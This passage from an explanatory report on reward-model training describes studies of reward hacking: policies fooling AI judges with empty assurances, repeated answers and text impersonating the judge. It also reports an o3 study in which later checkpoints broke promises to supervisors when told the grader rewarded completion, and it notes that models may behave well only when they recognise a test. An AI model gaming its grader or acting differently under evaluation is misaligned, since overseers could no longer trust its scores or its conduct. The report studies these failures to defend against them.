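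Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% with either reward, and the two curves stayed close together. When Rentschler and Roberts continued the self-judged training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions either contained many empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion or stated the final answer repeatedly.

Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The policy found wrong solutions that most of the models accepted.

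Stopping early kept the accuracy gained so far, but choosing when to stop required correct answers. Giving the judge correct answers for a small share of the problems during training worked better. Accuracy remained stable when the judge saw answers for 10% of the problems and declined only slightly when it saw them for 1%.

Surprisingly, 1% was enough. One possible reason is that the reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability that a solution is correct. If the judge gives a wrong solution a probability of 0.99, the reward is −0.01, but if it is given the true answer and lowers the probability to 0.001, the reward is −6.9. A few checked problems can therefore produce very large corrections. DPO on stored pairs doesn't work this way, so checking 1% of the hospital group's pseudo-labels may not have the same effect.

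### Does training make a model aim to please its grader?

A policy can exploit a grader's weakness without representing the grader at all. For example, it can learn to write longer replies because they score well. It would be more worrying if the policy learned to work out what its grader rewards and acted on that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

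They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other, it was the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken: grader said to reward completion | Promise broken: grader said to reward honesty |
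|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers, although the trend varied between tests. Documents about the conflicting preferences of two parties other than the grader had about the same effect throughout training, which suggests that the later versions had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents claimed.

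Højmark and colleagues used reinforcement learning in which many outputs received a grade, and did not test DPO on stored pairs. Training on pseudo-labels still moves a policy toward outputs that a grader scores highly, so DPO could produce the same tendency, but the strength of the effect in o3 does not predict its strength under DPO.

The finding also complicates checks on the policy, since a model that behaves well because it recognises a test may not behave well in ordinary use. The hospital group should mix its test questions with ordinary ones so that the policy can't easily tell them apart.

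### Can a critic help the judge?

In debate training, one model (the writer) writes an answer, a second (the critic) tries to show that the answer is wrong, and a judge reads both before giving a verdict. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on maths problems with a policy built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and a weaker, fixed judge. The same policy played both writer and critic. If six of eight verdicts favoured the answer, the writer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

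Without a critic, the reward rose while accuracy eventually fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of answers contained text impersonating the judge or another participant. With a critic, accuracy stayed high for much longer. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the known answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with known answers.

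The critic could exploit the judge as well. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing long objections, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit its critiques to 50 to 150 words. Even then, it often quibbled about the wording of a problem. They report that another team's similar study, on an easier dataset, found that accuracy rose but exploitation of the judge got worse.

They also tried having the judge compare two solutions instead of assessing one, but the policy learned to exploit it faster because factors other than correctness influenced the judge's choice. Collecting preferences between outputs therefore does not by itself prevent this exploitation.

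For the hospital group, a critic could point out a missing warning or a wrong dose before the reward model scores a draft. But a false objection may be much harder to expose in a medical reply than in a maths solution, and debate training is slower and more complicated than training a single writer. The group might do better to start by showing clinicians critiques of a small sample of drafts and checking whether this helps them find more errors.

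### Which pairs should people label?

The simplest way to choose pairs for human labelling is at random. Active learning instead uses a model's current predictions to choose the comparisons from which the model should learn most. Many methods choose pairs the model is uncertain about, but it can be uncertain because the two drafts are almost identical, and then it learns very little from the label.

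Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use Fisher information, a measure of how much an observation is expected to reveal about a model's parameters. Suppose the reward model's last layer computes a weighted sum of features, and $\delta$ is the difference between the two drafts' features. If $P$ is the predicted probability that the first draft wins, the information in one label is

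$$I = P(1-P)\,\delta\,\delta^{\top}$$

The factor $P(1-P)$ is largest for an even split, but $\delta$ is larger for drafts that differ more. With a single feature, the product peaks at a margin of about 2.4, where the predicted probability is 0.92. Among the six drafts scored earlier, the pair with that margin is A at 2.1 and E at −0.3, not the near-tie between C and D. This calculation assumes the reward model's probabilities are accurate, but it explains why Shen and colleagues recommend moderate differences and broad coverage of the outputs.

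The experimental results are mixed. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) reported faster learning and better final results from choosing DPO pairs based on the policy's uncertainty about what to write and its confidence about which output was better. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method of this kind with newer models and labels from reward models and the GPT-5 family. It found no consistent gain in win rate over random selection, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

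Active selection did help in one unstable case. With Gemma-2B on harmlessness data, some runs with random selection collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. Active selection kept the losses below half a point. In D2PO, choosing the most uncertain pairs, those with the smallest score gap, usually worked about as well as choosing at random, and did worse on one task.

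*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had more success by looking for pairs of responses that differ widely in quality. Several small networks score each response, and the spread of their scores measures uncertainty. One of the two new selection rules picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in scores. Suppose draft A scores 2.1, give or take 0.1, draft G scores 1.0, give or take 1.5, and the worst draft scores −1.2, give or take 0.1. The largest plausible gap with the worst draft is 3.5 for A and 3.8 for G, so the rule picks G and the worst draft for labelling.

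Both new rules matched or beat fixed selection rules with as little as one-sixth of the labels. A large language model produced all the labels. The responses came from 30 models, so they differed widely. Drafts from a single policy are more alike, which may be why Oh and colleagues saw so little benefit.

There is also a theoretical argument against labelling whatever the reward model is unsure about. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that some common exploration methods can waste labels, and recommends using labels to learn the score differences that matter for improving the policy. For example, learning exactly how poor a certain kind of reply is won't help if the policy no longer writes it. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a selection method with a bound on the number of labels it needs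 for a given problem, but the hospital group can't work out from that bound how many hours the method would save.

### Recent outputs or an audit set?

The case for labelling recent outputs is stronger than the case for any particular way of choosing among them. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) updated the reward model and the policy as new comparisons arrived, and chose pairs by how much information they should provide. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method performed as well as training on a fixed set of 200,000. It also differed in other ways, so choosing better pairs can't explain all of the tenfold reduction in labels. The paper's forecast of a thousandfold reduction with a million labels is an extrapolation.

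Some labels should go to an audit set of randomly chosen questions, which the group uses only to check the policy and the reward model. If clinicians label only uncertain pairs, the reward model will look worse than it is, and if they label only pairs with large gaps, it will look better. The correction in Debiased DPO is also simplest with a random sample.

A small audit can detect a large drop in quality but not a slight one. If clinicians compare replies from the current and previous policies on 100 questions and prefer the previous policy's reply on 61, that would be fairly convincing evidence that the current policy is worse, while a 55–45 split could easily be chance. Detecting a drop in win rate from 61.5% to 59.7%, as in Fu and Xue's third round, would take more than 5,000 comparisons for each policy.

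Between audits, an updated reward model's score may help decide when to stop training. Singhal and colleagues found that it tracked the gold score well enough to choose a saved version of the policy. This worked because gold labels kept correcting the reward model. A rising score from a frozen reward model would be much weaker evidence of improvement.

If the clinicians could make another 300 comparisons, a reasonable plan would be to reserve 100 for audits and use the other 200 to compare drafts from the current policy, in several batches. For each batch, the group could choose questions at random from every main subject and skip pairs of nearly identical drafts. This split is a judgment, since none of these studies tested it with human labels. The group should also keep the audit verdicts out of training and avoid using them to choose between dozens of saved policies, because that would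 favor policies that did well on those 100 questions by chance.
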